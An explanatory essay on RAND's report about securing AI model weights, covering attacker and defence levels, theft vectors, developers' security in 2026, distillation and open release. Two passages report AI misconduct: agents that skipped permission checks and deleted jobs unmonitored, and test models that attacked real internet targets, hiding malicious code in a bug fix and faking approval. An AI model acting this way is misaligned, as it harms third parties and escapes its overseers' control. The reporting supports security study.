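# RAND's report Securing AI Model Weights and what states can take by theft

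## What is the RAND report, and how does it rank attackers?

*Securing AI Model Weights* is a report on how to protect advanced AI models from theft. RAND, an American nonprofit that does public policy research, published it in May 2024. RAND (2024) sorts attacking operations into five levels of capacity, lists 38 methods of theft, estimates how feasible each method is at each level, and sets out five matching levels of defence. RAND wanted to create a shared vocabulary because AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied stronger security to more capable models, but outsiders had no agreed way to tell which attacks a given set of measures would stop.

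Others have since used the report in a different dispute, over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download. They argue that publishing a model gives a powerful state little if that state could steal it anyway. Whether this holds depends a good deal on what counts as a state and as a theft, and RAND defines both fairly specifically.

### What a thief gets

A large language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, which training adjusts using a large body of data until the model's outputs become useful. The finished numbers are the model weights. (Engineers distinguish weights from biases, but RAND uses "weights" for everything the model learns.) The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, take up terabytes.

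Producing a model's weights is expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, not counting talent and infrastructure. Someone who copies the weights pays none of this. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in an interview that copying saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that training costs were still rising fast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

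The thief still needs computing power to run the model. RAND put this at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the network before training begins. The architecture is harder for a developer to hide than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. Nevo added that the thief needs some competence in machine learning, and called all of these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That seems right for a group that wants a model's help with one project, but less obviously so for a government that wants to run a stolen model across its whole economy, since the cost adds up at that scale and the government would need access to enough chips.

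Stealing a model's weights also removes the developer's controls. A company that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it, cut them off, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the model privately and train the refusals away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research know-how, contrasts the two kinds of theft. Stolen know-how helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately, without further research.

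How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants it for. Nevo acknowledged that in a contest between countries, a stolen model loses some of its value when the next generation arrives, though he thought it might still save the thief years. His own worry was misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

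All of this assumes a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer while customers send it requests over the internet. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Publication also can't be undone. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model of its day: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Nevo didn't consider either much of a security failure. Meta had been giving Llama to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway, and Mistral had shared its model freely with clients, one of whose employees uploaded it.

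One of RAND's 38 methods, distillation, requires no break-in. Someone sends a model a great many queries through its ordinary interface and trains a second model on the answers. The second model picks up abilities from the first, but the attacker never obtains the original weights. RAND includes distillation because the report covers mimicry as well as copying. Model extraction also uses queries but tries to recover the actual weights, and researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way. The distinction matters for claims about what a state "could steal anyway", because a distilled model is an imitation that the thief has had to pay to train.

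### Who wrote it, and how

The report has six authors. Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley worked at RAND, and Dan Lahav worked at Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Nevo ran RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. He now directs its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). RAND's supporters funded the work through gifts. An interim version came out in 2023.

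Securing AI Model Weights is based mainly on interviews with 32 people (the figure in the methods chapter; it is 31 in the conclusion). More than half worked or had worked at frontier AI companies: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff, and four independent AI experts who used to work at such companies. Another six were government national security personnel who specialise in information security, and they were the only interviewees from the part of government that sees state operations at first hand. The rest were six prominent figures from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The report also draws on academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

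RAND compiled its list of attack vectors, its term for methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, from the literature and from experts' suggestions. It usually included a vector because there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented judged new but likely, among them several attacks specific to AI, and vectors that several experts testified attackers had used in cases that never became public. This last group consists of a small number of advanced state techniques, which outside readers can't check. Besides hacking, the list includes bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins.

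For each vector, the experts then estimated how likely an operation at each level was to succeed. RAND drafted scores, asked the experts to correct them, and then held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published numbers are therefore a rough midpoint of expert opinion, not a true average. RAND also discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states.

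### Five levels of attacker

RAND calls its scale operational capacity, or OC. The figures below describe the strongest operation at each level, so a weaker or cheaper one can still belong to that level.

| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
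| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer skills and resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Syndicates: major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders: access to sensitive resources |
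| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, with state infrastructure and access developed over decades |

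The levels classify operations, not the organisations behind them. If a skilled criminal group launches a cheap, untargeted attack, that attack is an OC2 operation. RAND also describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

OC3 is an odd category because it includes both a ten-person criminal gang and a single disgruntled researcher, along with well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND groups them because defending against any of them costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. Another reason, which Nevo gave in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, is that a defender has to assume both the insider and the gang will get past the first line of defence. The insider is already behind it, and the gang may have zero-days, which are software flaws that nobody else has found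 yet.

Non-state attackers are not necessarily weak, since the lower categories, OC1 to OC3, include the company's own employees. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or a little over one in three. The 98 percent figure is hypothetical, but Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in 50 people.

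States, for their part, occupy two levels, and the distance between them is large. OC4 takes in many of the leading state-sponsored hacking groups and many intelligence agencies around the world. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run operations of this size more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. In money, the step from OC4 to OC5 is a factor of 100, while the step from a crime syndicate to an ordinary state operation is a factor of ten. (Money understates that lower step, since no syndicate can buy legal cover or a tap on a country's communications.)

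Nevo said that OC4 is the most that most countries can do, while a few operate at that level every day. He compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. He also mentioned the many Russian and Chinese groups that pursue goals such as stealing commercial secrets, where getting caught is tolerable. "States could steal it" can therefore mean that dozens of intelligence agencies could take the weights in a normal year's work, or that two or three governments could take them if they made the theft a national priority and gave up something else to do it. We can infer little about the many governments that never get past OC4 from an argument that relies on the second meaning.

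The state attackers RAND describes are mostly foreign and work in secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* warns that a developer will find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within its borders.

### Five levels of defence

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the categories of attackers. Each level is defined by the operations a system should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

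- SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts (OC1). Ordinary commercial security products and sensible settings are enough.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic work by professionals (OC2). It applies industry best practice throughout the company and keeps weights on servers, never on staff laptops.
- SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the company runs a programme against insider threats.
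- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4). Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights sit.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations (OC5). Outside production use, the weights sit on a network with no link to the outside world.

The wording is deliberately weaker for SL5, the top level, because RAND judged that no one could yet achieve it. The number of independent security layers required also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

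RAND assigned each security measure to a level by identifying the weakest class of attacker that had a realistic chance of succeeding with the method the measure guards against, then adjusted the assignments over several rounds with the experts. The report describes the result as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that implements every SL3 measure has not proved that it can stop a crime syndicate, and another company might reach the same protection by different means. The report leaves developers and governments to decide which level a particular model needs. They would have to weigh how dangerous the model is and whether others can already get something comparable.

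Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales without changing any numbers and based their own framework for protecting research know-how on them.

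## How easily could a state steal a frontier model, by the report's estimates?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives a table of feasibility scores for each of the 38 attack vectors at each of the five levels of operational capacity. It doesn't give a single figure for the chance that a state steals a frontier model. A score of 1 means that one operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding with that vector, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80.

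By these scores, an ordinary state operation (OC4) has at least a 60 percent chance of success with 18 of the 38 attack vectors, and a top state's highest-priority operation (OC5) has that chance with 29. But RAND defined success loosely and assumed a weakly protected target, so the scores are weaker evidence than they first appear that a state could steal an actual frontier model.

### The 38 attack vectors

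The vectors fall into nine categories. The last three columns below count the vectors in each category that score 4 or 5.

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that the company hasn't updated | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 3 | 4 |
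| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a backdoor that someone built into a security product | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine learning software that the company relies on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping communications | 0 | 1 | 2 |
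| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting past guards and locks | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier's product | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Amateurs (OC1) have no scores of 4 or 5. Lone professionals (OC2) have two, for deceiving staff and for attacking out-of-date software.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo's main example of a real breach was the SolarWinds hack, a supply chain attack that began in 2019. He attributed it to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group altered an update to network management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the group then chose more than 200 of them to spy on, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. By one estimate, it had access for 14 months before anyone noticed.

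### Where states pull ahead of criminals

Ordinary state operations (OC4) score 4 or 5 on only five more vectors than crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). OC5 operations do so on another eleven, six of which involve human intelligence or physical access. The number of vectors with the full score of 5 rises even faster, from two at OC3 to nine at OC4 and 20 at OC5.

Some individual rows make the pattern clearer.

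| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software the company hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate as an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside link | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
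| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The report estimates that states have little advantage over other attackers in social engineering. Even an amateur has a roughly even chance of success, and a criminal gang is as likely to succeed as a superpower. With bribery, the gang does as well as an ordinary intelligence agency. States have a much larger advantage in getting an agent hired, where no non-state attacker has more than a 20 percent chance and an OC5 operation has more than an 80 percent chance. The scores for evading physical access controls are the same as those for getting an agent hired.

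The gap between criminals and ordinary state operations is probably larger than the five-vector difference suggests. Each OC3 score describes whichever of that level's varied attackers is best at the method, so no one attacker is necessarily good at all 13 methods. Counting only 4s and 5s also leaves out increases among the lower scores, such as the rise from 1 to 3 for placing a candidate.

The report is inconsistent about how many vectors only states can use. Nevo and colleagues put the number at about a dozen in their summary and at eight in the main text, where they define these vectors as ones that score 1 at OC1 to OC3 and above 1 at OC4 or OC5. By that definition the table has nine. Eight rise above 1 at OC4, and military takeover does so only at OC5. Four of the nine appear in the rows above. The other five are:

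- deliberate backdoors in access control products
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a machine's power use or timing
- breaking into protected hardware
- using leverage over the company as an organisation

The meaning of "infeasible" matters more here than whether the right number is eight or nine. A vector counts as infeasible for criminals if it scores 1, which allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If ten gangs each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent.

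### Why no score is the chance of stealing a model

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only the security that any company can easily get, which is equivalent to SL1. A frontier developer at SL3 would be harder to attack, and the table has no scores for that case. (If a vector is about beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.)

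The bar for success is also low, since an attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Breaking into a work laptop counts if it leads towards the weights, but not if the laptop has no useful permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made this more explicit in 2026, writing that a vector is a single technique and that a real campaign typically chains several together. In Nevo's account, the SolarWinds attackers first went through companies that resell Microsoft's products, then used a flaw in Microsoft's login system to collect passwords. They probably got into SolarWinds this way, and only then could they alter the update.

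Finally, the scores reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, given its costs and risks. This is presumably one reason military takeover gets only a 2 at OC5, since these states have armies but few would start a war over a data centre.

An attacker can score high on every step of a theft and still have only about an even chance of getting the weights. Suppose a theft requires three independent steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance at each, which is the border between a score of 4 and a score of 5. The chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

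Each score covers only one operation, and the attacker can try again. If two independent attempts each have a 51 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.49 × 0.49), or 76 percent. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, though a state would direct only a few of its operations at any one AI company.

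The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. A failed attempt may alert the company, and whatever stopped the first attempt may well stop the second. But an attacker who fails with one vector can switch to another. RAND points out that different categories of attack often provide separate routes to the weights, so a company with otherwise excellent security can still lose them through a poorly protected copy. The real chance could be well above or below 76 percent, and nobody can calculate it from the table.

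The same arithmetic explains why RAND's higher security levels require more independent layers of defence. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting through each layer, the four layers of SL4 cut the overall chance to 41 percent and the eight layers of SL5 cut it to 17 percent. Nevo made the general point to Rodriguez and Harris, but he added that layers work best against someone with one or two zero-days. A state might have 50 or 100. If that stock raised its chance at each layer to 95 percent, it would get through all eight layers 66 percent of the time. (These percentages are also only illustrative.)

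The scores are for 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack vectors as ones that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks, including distillation. Most of the experts agreed that they didn't know how feasible the AI-specific attacks were or would become.

### What it would take to stop a state

SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders, mainly reduces the number of ways an attacker can get in. The company keeps the weights on dedicated devices and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, gives the team access to their design and code, and has the team test what a malicious insider could do.

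At SL4, the company builds protections into specialised hardware at the most critical points, rather than trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. One such protection is the limit on outgoing data, which can work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

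Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. Many of the experts independently recommended it as the next step, and RAND considered it feasible in the near term, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. At SL4, the company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

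At SL5, nobody gets unsupervised access to the place where the weights are stored. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it protects the weights as strictly as the US government protects its most restricted Top Secret material. It also provides personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. If something critical breaks on the isolated network, engineers can't connect an outside device to find the fault, even if that prolongs the outage.

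Much of the difficulty in reaching SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024, comes from serving customers over the internet. The isolated network doesn't cover this kind of production use. RAND didn't believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of interactions with them, similar to the hardware modules that already protect cryptographic keys.

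RAND left out measures that would require novel research or might turn out to be impossible, so the rest mostly require engineering. As an example rather than a forecast, Nevo and colleagues mention developing and deploying the critical measures in five years, which would mean by 2029. They weren't sure the measures would be developed and deployed at all unless someone pressed for it. They also thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

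The report's pessimism is about the most capable attackers. RAND doesn't call SL4 impossible, although confidential computing, one of the important measures for SL4, wasn't ready.

### How much the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed even about whether defence against states is possible. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including OC5, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation.

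Nevo discussed a similar range of views with Rodriguez and Harris. He said past breaches clearly show that standard industry practice does not stop every state. He also thought that saying nothing can stop the most capable states slightly overstates the problem, because countries are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it. He saw "huge uncertainty" between these two views. Past breaches are weaker evidence against the experts who favoured SL3, because SL3 requires much more than standard practice.

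Many of the disputes over particular measures were about how much of a burden they would be. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts were just as divided over the limit on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

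Experts still disagree about whether strong security is worth the cost. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting research know-how, both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong measures would have high costs, but they differed over whether the trade was worth making. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for expensive physical measures such as shielded facilities, but most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts presumably know more about what states do, but they may also be used to workplaces where productivity matters less than at an AI company.

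Opinions on the feasibility scores varied widely for physical access, human intelligence, supply chains, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. They varied much less for ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Eight of the eleven vectors that score 4 or 5 for OC5 but not for OC4 belong to the disputed categories, so the table is least reliable in the part that matters most for judging what a top state can do.

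RAND warned that the scores may be too low. It assumed that states have methods that outside experts don't know about, and expected existing methods to become easier. The public record is also a poor guide, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. As an example of how long a method can stay hidden, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking encryption that became publicly known in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known about the method since about the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the US National Security Agency.

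Estimates based on cost can mislead in the same direction. An analyst might price a serious browser flaw at $500,000 and conclude that few attackers would spend that much on one target, but a state that already has the flaw can reuse it at little extra cost. Some states also get flaws without buying or finding them. Nevo described Chinese regulations that require anyone with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its own hackers.

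Most of these reasons apply far more to states than to criminals, and secrecy makes them hard to check. But the scores also assume an SL1 target, which makes them too high for any company with better security. The developer's security determines which error is larger for a given model.

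## How well are leading developers protected now, and what have states taken?

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have security at or just below SL3. A company at SL3 can likely stop criminal gangs and insiders, but has no assurance against even an ordinary state operation (OC4). A company just below SL3 can't fully count on stopping the gangs either. No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, though American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying such models' abilities through distillation.

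### The December assessments

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The ratings use RAND's scale and cover digital and physical routes to the weights. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

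Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, told the newspaper on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this is well below what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. She thought the government should require them to do more.

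Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees reach sensitive material. These measures could all slow their research. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. RAND recommended similar measures in 2024, including help from the national security community.

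Anthropic disputed how the story described the assessments, and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor can miss undisclosed defences, though they can miss weaknesses just as easily. Even with full access, an assessor couldn't use a checklist of measures to prove that a company would stop an attack.

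A separate essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Neither estimate came from inside a company, so I give their agreement less weight.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's own account supports the newspaper on the main point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, includes an appendix on the security of its weights. A security blogger's commentary with a confusingly similar title, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes which attackers that appendix covers:

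- In scope are cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies.
- Out of scope are sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days.

These are the limits of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop the excluded attackers, and that it is investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

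The attackers in scope correspond roughly to OC3 and below. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is harder to match to RAND's levels, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. RAND's OC3 insider has fewer skills and resources than a crime syndicate, so Anthropic may mean someone more capable. But if the two groups overlap, ASL-3 falls short of SL3 by design, which might explain a rating of "just below". Whether a state group is excluded depends partly on its method. One that attacks software the company forgot to update doesn't fit the description of the excluded attackers, and Anthropic presumably expects to stop it.

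Anthropic's statement is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Anthropic can't inspect a rival's systems, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's. The public evidence about OpenAI's security level therefore comes mostly from Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access, limits on how fast data can leave, a block on any program not on an approved list, and hourly reauthentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. RAND asks for approval by more than one person at SL3 and for hardware that limits outgoing data at SL4, so a company can have something like an SL4 measure while still lacking parts of SL3. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell how much the controls cover.

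Two incidents in the same report are reason to be cautious about any list of controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters blocked nothing in the traffic from its human feedback vendors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of what they would have flagged. In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of this and found out only because the jobs were gone.

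Neither incident involved theft of weights. But defence against insiders depends on noticing unusual activity, and Anthropic missed such activity for eleven months in one case and until after it had caused damage in the other. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

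### Why the defence is getting harder

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons to expect that protecting the company's model weights will get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. And as developers close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

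A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 illustrates the second reason. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The most serious was an attempted supply chain attack. The agent searched for a software project to attack and picked the wrong one. It then registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor, hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

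In its levels, RAND assumes that a more capable operation needs more people. If one person with a few AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, headcount no longer indicates an operation's level. The attempt was clumsy and doesn't show that one person can already do this, but it suggests that the 2024 scores for lesser attackers (OC1 to OC3) could fairly soon be too low.

### What the developers' policies require

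Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels by name. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 bases its security requirements on OpenAI's own ratings, High and Critical, of how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic's policy sets a goal for defending against the strongest attackers but does not assign it a RAND security level. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's plan to complete "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic intends to finish them by the time AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 it said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the projects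 are due by its own schedule. In August, by thezvi's reading, it had reported only marginal progress on these projects and the other measures it planned for the threshold.

The same policy recommends that, across the industry, theft of a model's weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. This standard is much stricter than Anthropic's current protections, which do not cover sophisticated insiders.

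### Thefts and leaks on record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Accounts of the Financial Times story a year later describe companies as vulnerable but don't report that anyone has taken their weights.

This is consistent with the Llama and Mistral leaks that RAND cites. Both began with outsiders the developer had given the weights to, so they are very weak evidence about whether an attacker can get past a company's defences.

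The lack of public cases is weaker evidence that states haven't stolen models than that criminals haven't. A criminal who steals a model probably wants to sell it, demand a ransom or show off, all of which risk exposure. A state has good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would prompt the company to cut off its access. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice the theft. If it does, it might tell only the government.

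As a made-up example, suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that criminals have stolen a frontier model, and the same chance for states. Suppose also that a criminal theft would have become public 80 percent of the time and a state theft 10 percent of the time. After seeing no public case, we should lower our estimate for criminals to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent, but our estimate for states only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47 percent.

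None of this is evidence that a state has stolen a model. A government that ran a stolen model across its economy would struggle to hide the theft, so the argument from secrecy is strongest for a stolen model that a small group uses for a few purposes.

The thefts that have come to light were of things other than model weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them roughly two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon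 filters off* confirms that nobody took weights or reached customer data.

### Distillation

Access of that kind is enough for distillation, which thezvi thought was the most worrying thing the contractors could have done with it. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory about large-scale distillation by six Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) also covers illicit distillation, among other misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

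RAND warned in 2024 that its scores for distillation (2 at OC4 and 3 at OC5) could change very quickly. If six companies are distilling American models at scale, the scores now look too low.

RAND's levels may be the wrong measure of who can distil a model. They rank attackers mostly by their hacking skills, spies and infrastructure, whereas distillation takes chips, machine learning engineers and a great many accounts. A large AI company has the chips and engineers without any help from an intelligence service. But knowing that a company distils a model isn't enough to judge how close its copy comes to the original.

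Anthropic counts an incident as a distillation attack only if someone gets around its controls, such as regional restrictions, to collect outputs systematically and train another model on them. To count as successful, an attack must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology.

Anthropic's main defence is to hide the parts of the output that are most useful for training other models. It shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and since Claude Fable 5 it has also had a smaller model paraphrase many of the comments the main model writes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its service. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes them as "not yet highly robust" against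 someone who tries to get around them.

With this protection, customers also see less of what the model is doing. If it works, it strengthens Anthropic's third reason for expecting more attempts to steal the weights, because a state that can no longer distil a model has more to gain from stealing it.

### Research know-how

The information stolen in the 2023 breach at OpenAI was about how the company builds its models. RAND's 2026 framework for protecting algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers this kind of theft.

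Insights are harder to contain than weights, mainly because they are small. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a theft of weights by days would let the text of a hundred-page research memo through in under a second. Many employees need to know the insights to do their jobs, and they still know them when they leave for a competitor. Using the insights takes chips, data and engineers, so they are worth most to states and companies already building large models, and very little to a criminal gang.

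Some discoveries are useful to a thief even without the model that helped produce them. The NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten cryptographic systems. According to Mehta, US officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. A state that stole such software could use it on encrypted messages it had already collected.

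### The distance to SL5

A published standard for SL5, the level meant to protect weights against the most capable states, has existed since May 2026. According to the December assessments, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to move up two levels to meet it. Rosen's list suggests they haven't hurried because isolated networks and tighter access would slow them down while they are competing with each other.

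RAND gave five years as an example of how long the critical measures might take to put in place, and half of that time has now passed. According to Anthropic, no frontier developer can yet stop a state that attacks with a new chain of zero-days.

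## Does open release matter less for states than for lesser attackers?

People who think so reason roughly as follows.

1. A top state can steal a closed model's weights, so publishing them gives it little.
2. Lesser attackers (OC1 to OC3) can't steal the weights, so publishing gives them a lot.
3. The added risk of an open release therefore comes mainly from lesser attackers.

It is plausible that open release matters less for the few governments that can run OC5 operations, but much less plausible for other states. Even a top state gains something from an open release, because a stolen copy comes late and has to stay secret.

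RAND says only that securing particular copies of a published model has no value, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. It doesn't say which attackers those risks come from, or argue that open release matters less for states than for lesser attackers.

### Who makes the argument

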